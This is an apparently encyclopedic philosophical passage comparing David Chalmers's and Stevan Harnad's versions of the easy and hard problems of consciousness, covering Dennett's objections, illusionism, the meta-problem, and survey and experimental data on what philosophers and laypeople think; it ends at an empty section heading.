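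The philosopher John Campbell agreed with Harnad that meaning has something to do with consciousness, but he thought the connection was through sensory awareness, not a feeling of meaning something. He argued that people who have never experienced colours do not know what they are talking about when they use colour words, however accurately they use them. He considered any feeling of meaning something just a by-product of understanding words through sensory awareness. He imagined saying "That hurt" after someone stuck a pin in him, and asked whether the pain would be the feeling of meaning.

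Harnad replied that being hurt feels different from saying "That hurt" and meaning it, although the second feeling may draw on the first. He also allowed that when someone says that a cat is on a mat, the feeling of meaning it may come mostly from recognizing or picturing the cat and the mat. This brings him close to Campbell, but they still disagree about whether grounded words need a further feeling to mean something. The pound example does not settle this, because a speaker might just be picturing a coin in one case and a bathroom scale in the other.

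In 2024 Harnad described both meaning and understanding as having an easy side and a hard side. If he is right, the hard problem extends well beyond pains and colours. Explaining how someone follows a conversation would also mean explaining why understanding what the other person is saying feels like something.

### Why we are not zombies

None of this requires zombies to be possible, and Harnad doubts that they are. In a debate on the website Consciousness Online (2011), he thought it unlikely that anything could pass T3 without feeling. He added that we will never explain why, and that only the robot could know for sure whether it felt. That year he told the philosopher Joel Marks that he wouldn't kick such a robot.

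In 1995 Harnad had offered a reason for this belief. Natural selection acts only on what creatures do, which is also all we can observe in others. It could not have favoured conscious creatures over zombies that did exactly the same things, yet it produced us. Harnad took some comfort from this, because engineers who aim only to reproduce our full capacities will have no less to guide them than evolution had, and may also produce something conscious. But evolution produced our capacities in one particular way, and this doesn't tell us whether a robot that worked quite differently inside would also feel.

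The belief that nothing can pass T3 without feeling is also hard to reconcile with the argument about causal room. If feeling contributes nothing to what we can do, there is no obvious reason why everything that can do what we do should feel, and Harnad does not claim to have one. Anyone who could give such a reason would have solved the hard problem, or at least a large part of it.

By 2025 Harnad had lost patience with the word "zombie", which he dismissed as the product of "idle thought-metaphysics". He said he wanted a causal explanation of how and why we feel, which he called an empirical problem, rather than a logical proof that beings with our abilities must be conscious. If zombies turned out to be impossible, the zombie argument against physicalism would fail, but he would still want to know what makes them impossible.

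## The view that there is no separate hard problem

Chalmers and Harnad both think a complete account of what people do would leave something unexplained. Materialists have disagreed with them in two main ways, which Chalmers labelled in 1997. Type-A materialists think there is nothing to explain beyond the functions. In their view, someone who knew how a burn sends signals to the brain, and how those signals make a person flinch, swear, remember and complain, would know everything about the pain. Type-B materialists accept that the concept of pain differs from the concept of any function, so it makes sense to ask why the functions come with pain. But they expect a physical answer, usually that the pain is identical to some process in the brain.

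Some type-A materialists say that consciousness does not exist, but more of them say that it does, as long as the word means something like the ability to report one's own states. Their view is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that pain is identical to a function. Neuroscientists might discover such an identity, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, but that kind of discovery connects two concepts that people previously had separately. Type-A materialists think that once we understand the functions, we have nothing left to connect them with.

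### Life, heat and light

Among the materialists who replied to Chalmers's 1995 paper, only Daniel Dennett openly took the type-A position. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) imagined a vitalist who addresses molecular biologists much as Chalmers had addressed neuroscientists. The vitalist tells them that the easy problems of life are explaining reproduction, growth, metabolism, self-repair and so on. The hard problem, he says, is life itself, because we can imagine something that did all these things and was not alive. Dennett replies that we can't. Anything that did all these things would be alive, and a vitalist who claims to have imagined otherwise is wrong about what he imagined. Dennett thinks Chalmers has given no good reason to believe that his own question is any better than the vitalist's.

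Dennett also explained why scientists might make this mistake. Crick had ended a book by admitting that he had said almost nothing about the redness of red. Dennett invented a neuroscientist called Crock, who writes a whole book on vision and then says the same about perception. Real brain scientists once came close to this when they treated vision as a kind of television that delivers a picture to a screen in the middle of the brain, where the work of understanding it could begin. But the analysis starts in the retina, and the brain has no inner viewer watching a screen. Dennett thinks that researchers who put off experience in the same way create their own hard problem, because they assign every function to some other part of the model and then find that no function explains what is left.

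In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) developed the point about television. Our sense organs convert light, sound and pressure into trains of nerve impulses. A DVD also carries colours in code, but its makers designed the code so that a screen could turn it back into coloured light. The brain never converts its impulses back in this way. It uses them as they are to guide behaviour, so no part of it turns the signals from a burnt hand into something that is itself painful. Dennett therefore wants researchers to ask what he calls the hard question: once something has become conscious, "then what happens?" For a burn, the answer would include distress, swearing, memories and a new wariness of stoves. He expects the hard problem to gradually disappear as scientists answer this question.

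Chalmers had already responded to the attack on the idea of an inner screen. He found it plausible that there is no place in the brain where everything comes together, but he thought this did not remove the hard problem. Whether processing happens in one place or all over the brain, we can still ask why it comes with experience.

Chalmers rejected the comparison with life partly on historical grounds. Vitalists asked how a merely physical system could reproduce, grow and adapt, and biologists explained how. Vitalists did not ask why these activities are also accompanied by life, and Chalmers thought it "no accident" that Dennett had to imagine a vitalist who did.

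Patricia Churchland had made a similar comparison with heat, and the philosopher Paul Churchland with light. Chalmers replied that physics explains how heat makes metals expand, starts fires and passes from one substance to another. Physics does not explain why hot things feel hot, but physicists can reasonably leave that question to people who study consciousness, who cannot pass it on to anyone else. Paul Churchland's imaginary sceptic about light appeals to a universe physically like ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers could make sense of such a universe only as one where light travels as usual but nobody has the experience of seeing. In his view, these examples seem to involve a hard problem only because they bring in experience.

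Dennett and Chalmers largely agree about the history of vitalism. Dennett himself wrote that it at least "had a project", which was to account for reproduction, metabolism and the rest. They disagree about whether experience is a further thing to explain, as Chalmers thinks it plainly is. The comparison with vitalism gives a reason for caution, since people can be confident that they have imagined something and be wrong. But to show that they are wrong about zombies, Dennett would also have to show that pain, like life, consists of functions.

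Anil Seth put a more tentative version of the comparison to Harnad in 2011, in the discussion that followed *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*. He wrote that biologists no longer look for an essence of life because they understand life as a cluster of processes, none of them necessary or sufficient on its own. He suggested that consciousness may be a cluster too, including a first-person perspective, a sense of agency, and scenes that are each unified and different from countless others. Seth wanted to find brain activity that explains such properties rather than merely accompanying them. For example, activity that is both highly integrated and highly differentiated might explain why we experience each scene as a whole and why it is one of many possible scenes. He thought it was asking too much to explain why consciousness exists at all, since physicists have explained a great deal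 about the universe without explaining why it exists. He left open whether explaining enough of the properties of consciousness would dissolve the hard problem.

Harnad replied that life was always a matter of doing. Living things move, grow, eat and replicate, and no vitalist could ever say what about these activities science could not explain in principle. With feeling, Harnad thinks he can say what resists explanation and why, and he gave Seth his argument about causal room. He did not think science could simply accept that feeling exists, as physicists accept that gravity does, because feeling is not a force. He also guessed that vitalists had been thinking of feeling all along without realizing it, though he offered no historical evidence.

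In his argument about causal room, Harnad assumes that scientists could explain everything we do without explaining feeling. Seth suggested that they might find they had explained feeling too, so the argument does not really answer him. But Seth's examples do not support his suggestion very well either. An explanation of why conscious scenes are unified takes for granted that they are conscious, which is the limit Chalmers saw in all research on the structure of experience.

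### Subtracting the functions

Besides drawing comparisons, Dennett listed what impressed him about his own consciousness, including his delight in some things and dismay over others, his sinking feelings of foreboding, his inability to keep more than a few items in mind, and the way the memory of a loved one's death could move him to tears. He considered all of these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them. "Subtract them away, and nothing is left," he wrote, except a "weird conviction" in some people that there is a residue with no power to move, delight or annoy us.

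The argument has some force in the case of a burn. If we take away the flinch, the distress, the wish for it to stop, the difficulty of thinking about anything else, and the later fear of stoves, it is hard to say what would remain, or why anyone would call it pain. Dennett thinks people who believe in a remainder need evidence for it that does not already assume it exists. He mocked Chalmers's proposal that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, like mass, by inventing "cutism", the theory that physics needs a fundamental property of cuteness because some things are just plain cute.

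Chalmers found the list incomplete. When he looked inward, he noticed the experience of emotion and of the scene in front of him far more than the abilities Dennett mentioned, and he didn't think it obvious that a feeling of foreboding is only a function. He also thought the argument had the wrong form, and illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. If we take away the hue, perhaps nothing worth noticing is left, but this doesn't show that colour is only hue. Similarly, pain might be impossible without its functions and still be more than them. This is a good reply to the argument as Dennett stated it. As for independent evidence, Chalmers said that experience is one of the things that need explaining, so nobody introduces it as a hypothesis to explain something else.

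Dennett and Chalmers each assume part of what they are trying to prove. Dennett wants evidence that shows up in reactions and abilities, and by that standard only functions could ever need explaining. Chalmers admitted that he starts from a concept of consciousness he has already separated from the functions. He put the burden of proof on Dennett because most people find it obvious that there is something to explain beyond the functions, and Dennett has called his own position counterintuitive.

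In 2001, Harnad went through another of Dennett's papers almost line by line in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*. Dennett had proposed a method he calls heterophenomenology, in which scientists take people's beliefs and reports about their experience as data without assuming that they are true. Harnad granted that the feelings themselves could count as data too. He argued that even if scientists could predict every feeling perfectly from the brain and behaviour, they would still not have explained how or why a pinch hurts.

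Harnad complained that Dennett kept discussing which feelings people have instead of why they have any. Dennett showed an audience two alternating pictures in which a cupboard door changed colour, and many people took a long time to notice. Dennett asked whether their experience of the colour had been changing all along. People do not know what to say, and Dennett took this as a sign that the philosophers' concept of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, is a mess. Harnad thought the example made no difference to the hard problem because the viewers were feeling something the whole time.

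Dennett made a more troubling point about belief when he wrote that Chalmers, if he suddenly turned into a zombie, would go on insisting that he was conscious and would be "none the wiser". Harnad replied that a zombie has no convictions at all, because he thinks a belief is no different from a sentence in a book unless it feels like something to hold it. A zombie therefore can't have mistaken beliefs by Harnad's definition, though by Dennett's it has all the same beliefs as we do. Much of the disagreement follows from the choice between these definitions, neither of which is neutral.

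In the same paper Dennett put Harnad on the "B Team", with Chalmers as captain, against his own "A Team". The teams do not match Chalmers's two types of materialist, since Chalmers is not a materialist. Harnad said there should be a C Team for people like him. He agreed with Chalmers that explaining the mind's functions leaves feeling unexplained, but he considered the hard problem insoluble and saw no prospect of a separate first-person science. He also thought a zombie physically identical to one of us was about as likely as a body with mass but no gravity.

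The philosopher David Rosenthal took an approach close to the one Dennett recommends, breaking experience into functional parts from the start. In the 2011 discussion with Harnad, he divided a conscious pain into a quality, such as throbbing, and the person's awareness of it. He argued that we identify the quality by its role in perception, and that it can occur unconsciously, as colours and shapes do when an experimenter hides an image too quickly for anyone to notice it. The pain becomes conscious when the person has a thought about being in that state. If both parts are things that brains can do, no hard problem remains.

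Harnad answered that a quality nobody feels is just a property that the brain has detected, as a robot might. He also thought Rosenthal had to explain why any awareness is felt before he could use our awareness of our own states to explain feeling. Rosenthal regards the idea that a quality can't be separated from our awareness of it as a theory that now passes for common sense, but Harnad does not consider it a theory that we know what we feel because we feel it.

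### One thing under two concepts

Type-B materialists do not have to deny that pain is more than the concept of its functions. Thomas Clark (1995), in *Function and Phenomenology*, objected instead to how Chalmers posed the problem. Chalmers asked why experience "arises from" certain processes, and Clark thought this wording already treats experience as a product of the processes and so as separate from them. He proposed that experience is identical to certain processes that represent the world and use the information to control behaviour. If so, experience does not arise from these processes, and the hard problem that remains is to discover by experiment which processes they are.

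Clark admitted that the identity is not obvious and that research might refute it. He argued that scientists should start from the simplest hypothesis and posit something new in nature only if they have to. He also thought the identity made the idea of zombies much less appealing, since we can coherently imagine the processes without the experience only if we assume they may be different things.

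Chalmers was attracted to type-B materialism for many years before he gave it up. He told Clark that the wording makes no difference, because we can equally well ask why certain physical systems are conscious. His main objection was that other identities can be deduced from other facts and don't have to be assumed. Anyone who knows what DNA does, and what the word "gene" means, can work out that genes are made of DNA. But someone who knew everything about C-fibres, and had the concept of pain, could not work out that their firing is pain. Clark has to add this as a basic fact, and elsewhere in science only fundamental laws are basic in that way. Chalmers concluded that Clark's identity plays the same role as one of his own psychophysical laws.

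David Papineau had argued that identities don't have explanations. Once we know that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain, there is no point in asking why he was. Here type-B materialism comes closest to denying that there is a hard problem, because "why is this process painful?" would amount to asking why something is itself. Chalmers replied that we could at least derive the fact about Twain from other facts. Clark and Chalmers therefore both accept a link between brain and experience that nobody can derive, but they disagree about whether it is an identity or a law. If it is an identity, the pain has all the effects of the brain process, which is a problem for Harnad's claim that there is no causal room for feeling.

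### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Type-A materialists, who hold that explaining the functions explains everything, still have to explain why so many philosophers think otherwise. Dennett called the belief in qualia a "theorist's illusion" and quoted Richard Power's explanation of it. A portrait has a medium, oil on canvas, and a content, the person it shows. According to Power, we are aware of the content of our own thoughts and perceptions but never of their medium, which is brain activity. Because we expect them to have a medium, as portraits do, we imagine one made of something ghostly.

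The philosopher Keith Frankish defended a view of this kind in 2016 and called it illusionism. According to its strong form, people notice burns, mind them and say that they hurt, but these states have no special felt quality beyond this, and people only represent them as having one.

A common objection to calling pain an illusion is that the illusion would itself hurt. Harnad relied on a similar thought when he wrote that "seems" just means "feels like". On that reading, if it seems to someone that their hand hurts, they are feeling something. Dennett, by contrast, described a display in which a yellow blob appears to move although nothing on the screen does, and suggested that its seeming to move is just the viewer's judging that it moves. If seeming is judging, an illusion of pain need not involve any feeling. The objection therefore works only for people who already accept Harnad's sense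 of "seems", although that is probably how most people with a burnt hand would understand the word.

Illusionists have to explain why people believe there is a hard problem. In 2018 Chalmers named this task the meta-problem of consciousness, and Díaz takes it up in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* People say and write that they cannot see how brain activity could hurt. Saying and writing are behaviour, so the meta-problem is one of Chalmers's easy problems and falls under what Harnad calls doing. Researchers can work on it whatever they think about the hard problem.

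Explaining why people think there is a hard problem might undermine the problem itself. Suppose neuroscientists trace every step that leads someone to say "nothing about my brain explains why this hurts", and none of the steps involves experience as something beyond brain processes. The person would have said the same thing without any such experience, so the fact that people say and believe it would be no evidence that such experience exists.

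Chalmers answered that his belief that he is conscious is justified partly by direct evidence, which a zombie lacks. Dennett quoted this answer in the paper that Harnad discussed, and pointed out that the zombie would claim to have direct evidence too. This does not refute Chalmers, but it means that he can't use the direct evidence to persuade someone who doubts it.

Explaining a belief does not always discredit it. For example, the explanation of why people believe in tables involves tables. If Clark is right, the explanation of why people say "it hurts" will involve pain, though neuroscientists may call it something else. The difficulty of explaining belief in feeling without discrediting it is greatest for anyone who thinks that feeling plays no part in producing what people say. Harnad's premise that science can explain everything people do without mentioning feeling implies that science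 can explain his own essays about feeling in the same way.

Solving the meta-problem would probably weaken arguments that start from what we can imagine about zombies more than any others, because it might trace those intuitions to a quirk of human thinking. It would have less effect on someone who says only that a burn hurts and asks why.

### What philosophers think

Chalmers's claim about the burden of proof depends partly on what most people think. In 1997, he mentioned informal surveys in which a large majority said that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts University, where Dennett worked. A proper survey can check whether most people hold this view, but not whether it is correct.

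In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. They had invited 7,685, according to a dataset description on Hugging Face, so fewer than a quarter took part. One question was "Hard problem of consciousness (is there one?)". PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that of the 998 philosophers who answered it, 62% accepted or leaned towards "yes", 30% accepted or leaned towards "no", and 8% gave some other answer.

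The question did not define the hard problem, so a "yes" could mean that no physical account will ever explain experience, or only that explaining it is a special kind of puzzle. Other results suggest that many respondents meant the weaker claim. In the full survey, 52% favoured physicalism about the mind. If the 998 were typical, some philosophers must believe both that the mind is physical and that there is a hard problem, because 52% and 62% add up to more than 100%. We would expect type-B materialists to hold both views.

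The question about zombies also helps to separate type-A from type-B materialists. Type-A materialists should find zombies inconceivable, and 16% of respondents did. Another 37% chose the usual type-B answer, that zombies are conceivable but not possible, and 24% thought them possible. Since 30% denied that there is a hard problem but only 16% found zombies inconceivable, many of those who denied it probably had reasons other than Dennett's.

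Specialists may be more inclined to see a problem. *Philosophy by Democracy* reports a poll of 28 people at the NEH Summer Institute on Consciousness and Intentionality, including Chalmers. Only one said there is no deep explanatory gap between physical processes and consciousness. Twelve said there is such a gap, ten said it is not a metaphysical gap, and four thought it could be closed in principle. They may have known the arguments better than most philosophers, but people who choose to spend a summer on consciousness are also more likely to find it puzzling.

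### What other people think

People who have never studied philosophy may not see the problem. Díaz describes a 2010 study in which Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers about robots. Most philosophers denied that a robot could see red or feel pain. The non-philosophers also tended to deny that it felt pain, but they generally agreed that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people do not have the philosophers' concept of experience, which covers both seeing red and feeling pain. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) followed up with a cross-cultural study and questioned whom Chalmers means when he says that "we" think there is a problem.

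Critics reply that "seeing red" may only mean detecting red, which robots can already do, so people could give these answers and still have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, also raised serious doubts about whether such experiments are valid.

Díaz tested whether people see an explanatory gap between brain activity and pain. In the first of four online studies, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular part of the brain, and that the exact location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They then rated two statements on a six-point scale. 81% agreed that this activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain "is just neural activity" in that region. They were about as willing to say the same of water and H2O. In a repeat with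 64 people, 81% and 77% agreed, and the amount of scientific information they had read made no significant difference, but this time they agreed more readily about water than about pain.

Another 60 people read a text describing pain as subjective, brain activity as objective, and the relation between them as controversial. Agreement fell to 47% for the statement about explanation and 57% for the statement that pain is just neural activity. Of the people who explained why they disagreed, about half thought that pain is something more than brain activity, and about half thought that the science was incomplete or poor. Díaz warned against relying on this breakdown of reasons, because the people who sorted the answers often disagreed with each other.

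In the last study, 119 people rated statements for and against a gap. On the combined scale, 41% leaned towards seeing a problem, 48% leaned the other way and 11% were in the middle. People who had a lower opinion of the science were more likely to see a problem, but being reflective or attentive to one's feelings made no significant difference. Díaz concluded that few people see a hard problem, and that those who do are reacting to the state of the science rather than to the nature of consciousness.

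The studies cast doubt on the idea that nearly everyone finds consciousness puzzling in Chalmers's way. But a change in the text cut agreement that brain activity fully explains pain from 81% to 47%, so it is hard to say what people think unprompted. Díaz admitted that "fully explains" is unclear. Someone who learns which brain activity makes a pain throb may call the throbbing explained without considering why it feels like anything. The result about the quality of the science is a correlation, and people may have rated the science poorly because they already believed that pain is more than brain activity. Díaz found no sign of this, but checked only whether attention to one's own feelings accounted for the link.

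Open questions avoid suggesting answers to people, but the replies don't always address the issue. Graziano and Christian asked 202 members of the public to say in their own words what consciousness is, and 89% described it as something receptive, such as possessing or knowing things. We can't tell from this whether they think the brain could explain consciousness.

Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, proposed a solution to the meta-problem based on two habits of thought. People tend to think that minds are separate from bodies and that living things have an inner essence located in the body. Berent tested the idea with the story of Mary, the scientist who leaves her black-and-white room and sees colour for the first time.

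Berent (2024) summarized the results in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*. In one experiment, 57 people compared Mary with Susan, an artist who learns the science of colour. They thought Mary's new experience was transformative and would show up in a brain scan, but did not think either was true of Susan's new knowledge. In another, 29 people gave higher ratings on both questions when Mary saw a red rose consciously than when she saw it too briefly to notice. The more transformative people thought an experience was, the more likely they thought it was to show up in the brain. Berent argued that if people were struck by Mary's experience because they sensed it was not physical, we would expect the opposite, or no connection.

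But Chalmers would not expect the opposite, because he accepts that experience accompanies brain activity and so would also predict a change in Mary's brain scan. In 2023 Berent acknowledged that the assumptions linking Chalmers's theory to these predictions go beyond what he claims. The experiments show that people connect Mary's experience with her brain, but do not show whether people think brain activity explains it. Berent also wrote that the results cannot settle whether consciousness is physical, though the 2024 paper concluded that the hard problem "likely arises from psychology".

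Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025) report a more recent survey in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*. They asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion, such as whether each is made up of physical processes and whether those processes are enough to produce it. People generally described digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and those with a stronger belief in an immortal soul were more likely to consider consciousness non-physical. Metzgar and colleagues think a theory of consciousness has to explain such beliefs, though they do not think theorists can take them at face value.

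This variety makes the meta-problem harder. Irvine, in a commentary on Chalmers's 2018 proposal, took seriously the possibility that some people have no sense of a hard problem, and argued that this fits badly with the proposed solutions. If a mechanism in every human brain produces the sense of a problem, we would need a further explanation of why only some people have that sense.

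## How far the two framings match

Harnad usually writes as if he and Chalmers mean the same thing by "easy" and "hard", and he answered Dennett's criticisms of Chalmers on his own behalf. In 2012 he credited Chalmers with having "given a name to a longstanding distinction", which Harnad explained as the distinction between doing and feeling. In a 2024 dialogue with ChatGPT, he again credited Chalmers with the label "hard problem", but he gave his own version of the easy problem, which is to explain all the cognitive things that humans can do.

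Harnad did the same in a 2021 paper that appears in his *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*. An author named Pereira had placed the study of sentience, the capacity to feel, among Chalmers's easy problems and kept the hard problem for "full consciousness". Harnad objected that this gets Chalmers "very wrong". He was right, because Chalmers's hard problem covers any experience, including a simple pain. But Harnad corrected Pereira with his own definitions rather than Chalmers's. His easy problem included how the body keeps its temperature and blood sugar steady, which is not on Chalmers's list.

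Chalmers distinguished doing from feeling in almost the same words as Harnad before either of them published on a "hard problem". *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), which he wrote in 1993, separates psychological properties, which have a characteristic causal role, from phenomenal properties, which have a characteristic feel. Chalmers wrote that psychological properties concern "the sort of thing the mind does" and phenomenal properties concern "the way it feels". Harnad quoted this passage in 2012 as proof that Chalmers knew the distinction. They were arguing about whether the right computation is enough for a mind, and Harnad did not object to how Chalmers drew the distinction.

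The table compares the two framings. Harnad's definitions of the two problems come from the abstract of *Alan Turing and the “hard” and “easy” problem of cognition*.

| Point of comparison | Chalmers | Harnad | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy side | Explain the functions associated with consciousness, such as discrimination, report and attention | Explain how and why we can do what we can do | Partial: the same kind of problem, with a different scope |
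| Brain activity | Mechanisms that perform functions | Doing inside the body | Exact: both put it on the easy side |
| Hard side | Explain why and how experience accompanies the functions | Explain how and why we feel | Exact in what needs explaining, partial in what would explain it |
| Belief | A state with a certain causal role, though experience helps to make up some beliefs | A disposition to act, plus what it feels like to believe | Mostly verbal |
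| Meaning | Belongs with language, which is a function | Grounding, words that others can interpret, and feeling | Mostly verbal |
| Why red looks the way it does | Partly a hard question | An easy question, if we take it for granted that red looks like something | Real difference |
| What a solution would provide | Basic laws connecting physical processes with experience | A causal explanation, including what feeling does | Real difference |

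### Sorting the seven easy problems

Several of Chalmers's seven items are plainly cases of doing. A robot can tell red things from blue ones, sort them into boxes and say "red", and Harnad would count all of this as doing whether or not the robot felt anything. Integrating information is also a case of doing. In 2021 Harnad described a control system that collects readings from many thermostats and continually adjusts their settings to suit the fuel supply and the weather. The system combines separate pieces of information and uses them, as Chalmers's item requires.

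Harnad assumes that thermostats feel nothing, while Chalmers has speculated that even a single thermostat might have some extremely simple experience. They could still agree that explaining how the fleet works is an easy problem, because whether a problem counts as easy or hard depends on what someone is trying to explain, not on whether the system feels.

Other items on the list, such as attention, have names that suggest feeling as well as doing. Harnad argued in 2001 that saying pain exists to draw attention to an injury, such as a burned hand, doesn't explain why pain is felt, because we can still ask why the attention has to be "felt attention" and not just "selective processing". How the brain selects the signals from the hand is an easy problem, but why the selection feels like anything is part of the hard one.

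Access to one's own internal states divides in the same way. Harnad's example in *Feeling, Causing and Explaining* is trying to remember someone's name. The name is stored somewhere in the brain, but until it comes to mind the person can't say it or use it to phone anyone. When it comes, the person gains access to the information, and knowing the name also feels different from searching for it. Both searching and knowing are felt, so gaining access doesn't take the person from an unfelt state to a felt one. A computer can look up the same name, and Harnad thinks it feels nothing before or after.

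For Chalmers, being awake means responding to one's surroundings, which can be entirely separate from feeling. Harnad asks which states are felt, and he includes dreaming and every level of wakefulness but not deep sleep or general anaesthesia. A dreamer is therefore asleep by Chalmers's definition but still feeling. Patients in a chronic vegetative state may be the opposite case. They have periods of sleep and waking and sometimes open their eyes, but Harnad thinks they perhaps feel nothing. So we could completely explain what keeps an animal awake without knowing which of its states are felt.

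The deliberate control of behaviour also has an easy part and a hard part. A mechanism can weigh information and press a button, but when a person presses one on purpose, it feels as if the finger moved because they felt like moving it. Harnad called this feeling of agency perhaps the most important feature of the hard problem.

None of these cases shows that Chalmers and Harnad disagree. Chalmers put only the functional side of each item on his list, and Harnad could ask his question about the plainer items too, since it feels like something to see that a mug is red. Words such as "attention" and "awake" just make it easier to forget whether we mean the function or the feeling. If we replace them with descriptions of what the system does, both put all seven items on the easy side.

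### Consciousness or the whole of cognition

Chalmers's and Harnad's easy problems differ more in scope. Harnad's includes riding a bicycle, learning to read and proving a theorem, whether or not anyone would call these abilities "consciousness".

Harnad's easy problem also includes things people do without being conscious of what guides them. In a 2011 reply to Rosenthal in *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*, Harnad described someone who sees a red object so briefly that they report seeing nothing, but then responds faster to the word "dead", which rhymes with "red", than to "glue". The brain has detected the colour and used it. For Chalmers such a case is useful mainly as a contrast with conscious perception, whereas for Harnad it is one more thing people can do that a theory of doing has to explain.

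Chalmers's argument covers more than the seven problems he listed, though. He wrote that the easy problems "include" those seven, and he said that cognitive scientists explain learning, memory, perception and language in the same way, by explaining how a system performs functions. He would therefore have no reason to class Harnad's extra abilities as anything but easy problems, and he left them out because they were not his subject.

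Harnad has not always counted the same functions as part of the easy problem. In 2021 he included everything that brains and bodies do internally, even the regulation of temperature and heart rate. In his 2025 reply to a student he left out "vegetative" functions and kept only cognitive ones. The 2021 version covers everything on Chalmers's list. The 2025 version might only partly cover one item, the difference between wakefulness and sleep, because patients who have lost all sign of cognition can still go through periods of both.

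### Belief and meaning

Chalmers put belief with learning and perception among the psychological properties. Following the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, he held that a state is a belief because of its place in a pattern of causes and effects. Someone who believes that a stove is hot keeps their hands off it, warns the children and says "yes" when asked if it is hot. Chalmers noted that some people would put belief with the phenomenal properties instead. He thought they were wrong, but added that his argument didn't depend on this.

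Harnad thinks belief involves both the easy and the hard problem. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*, he told Joel Marks that believing, desiring and doubting have an easy aspect, the dispositions and capacities to act, but are also felt. He thinks people who call unfelt tendencies "beliefs" are speaking loosely and confusing doing with feeling.

Harnad holds that believing is a felt state only while we are thinking the thought, and that the rest of the time the brain merely stores the information, as a book might. On his definition, someone in a deep, dreamless sleep has no beliefs. We would normally say that the sleeper still believes that stoves can burn. Chalmers's definition fits this ordinary way of speaking better, because the sleeper still has the dispositions and would act on them after waking.

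In a passage that Dennett quoted and Harnad discussed in 2001, Chalmers said that a zombie would not share all our beliefs, because experience helps to constitute the contents of some of them. If so, a zombie that said "my hand hurts" would lack the belief that we express with those words. Chalmers therefore accepts for some beliefs what Harnad says about all of them. They still differ over a belief like "the stove is hot", which a zombie could presumably share on Chalmers's account.

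Chalmers and Harnad disagree about meaning in a similar way. Chalmers counted language among the functions, and in his paper on computation he wrote that the content of a mental state, or what it is about, should depend on causation. Harnad thinks meaning also requires feeling, and in the 2011 debate on Consciousness Online he said that for him understanding, too, means "cognitive capacity + feeling". A participant named Robinson thought that feelings matter to whether something deserves moral concern, but not to whether it uses words meaningfully. Harnad disagreed, saying that the hard problem is "not just a moral matter".

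Chalmers's scheme can accommodate a division like Harnad's. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) proposes an easy and a hard problem of symbol grounding, modelled on Chalmers's two problems. Symbol grounding is the problem of how words connect with what they refer to. The easy problem is to explain meaning as a behavioural ability and function, and to reproduce it in artificial agents.

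The remaining disagreement between Chalmers and Harnad about belief and meaning is mostly about words. Both think that scientists can explain how people come to act on information and talk about it, and that conscious thought also has a felt side. Harnad reserves "belief" and "meaning" for cases with both a causal and a felt side, while Chalmers usually applies them to the causal side alone. The choice of words does not change how much there is to explain, but it does change what people can claim to have explained. A complete theory of how people hold a conversation could be a theory of meaning for Chalmers, but for Harnad it would be only part of one.

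### If someone solved one of the easy problems

We can also compare two problems by imagining one of them solved and seeing how much of the other is left.

If engineers built a robot that passed T3, Harnad's lifelong test of whether a robot can say and do what a person can, they would have solved his easy problem, at least in the form he usually gives it. For reports, Chalmers asks only how a system could produce them, and the robot's design would show one way. It would also show how a system could discriminate, integrate information, attend and control its behaviour. Sleep is less straightforward, because Chalmers asks for the bodily processes that make organisms behave differently awake and asleep. The robot would have to lie still at night to pass for a person, but it might do this with a timer. To learn how our own brains do these things, we would need a robot that passed T4, with internal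 workings like ours. Its design would solve all seven of Chalmers's problems.

The reverse does not hold if we take Chalmers's list literally. Neuroscientists who had solved only the seven problems would know how the brain picks out one voice in a crowded room and reports what that voice said, but they might not know how children learn to talk. If they also explained all the other functions that Chalmers's argument covers, they would come much closer to solving Harnad's problem.

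Harnad would still want a single system to perform all the functions together. Seven separate models of seven functions would not satisfy him, because each might work quite differently from us. Chalmers doesn't set this condition. It matters much more for people who build models than for people who study brains, since a brain already performs all the functions together.

### Why this feeling and not another

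Chalmers's and Harnad's hard problems are almost the same question. Chalmers asked, "Why is the performance of these functions accompanied by experience?" In the abstract of his 2001 commentary on Dennett, Harnad asked, "How and why are some functional states felt states?" Answering one question would seem to answer the other.

But Chalmers also wants to know why each process comes with the particular experience it does. He wrote that a complete theory should specify which physical systems have experiences and what sort of experience to expect from each. He thinks research on colour vision can supply only part of this, because it leaves out the intrinsic quality of red.

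Harnad wrote in 2001 that why feelings are "like this rather than like that" is "an easy question", which a successful theory of the brain would answer. The question takes for granted that we feel something, and for Harnad the hard problem is explaining why we do.

Harnad made the same point in reply to the psychologist Shimon Edelman in the discussion of *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*. Edelman thought that it was a mistake to ask why a ripe tomato looks red rather than, say, sweet, and that the only possible answer was "because". He thought scientists could explain why two shades of red look as different as they do, and he proposed to equate feelings with acts of telling things apart. Harnad answered that he was asking why telling things apart feels like anything, not why the tomato looks one way rather than another.

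Harnad has not shown that the question about red is easy. If someone could see red and green the other way round, as in Chalmers's example, and still make the same colour distinctions as us, we could not use a theory of how the brain distinguishes colours to work out which colours that person sees. To predict them, Harnad would already need to know which brain state goes with which feeling, and he would have to rely on correlations for that. He accepts such correlations as normal science, whereas Chalmers would want to know what principle explains them.

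### Laws and causes

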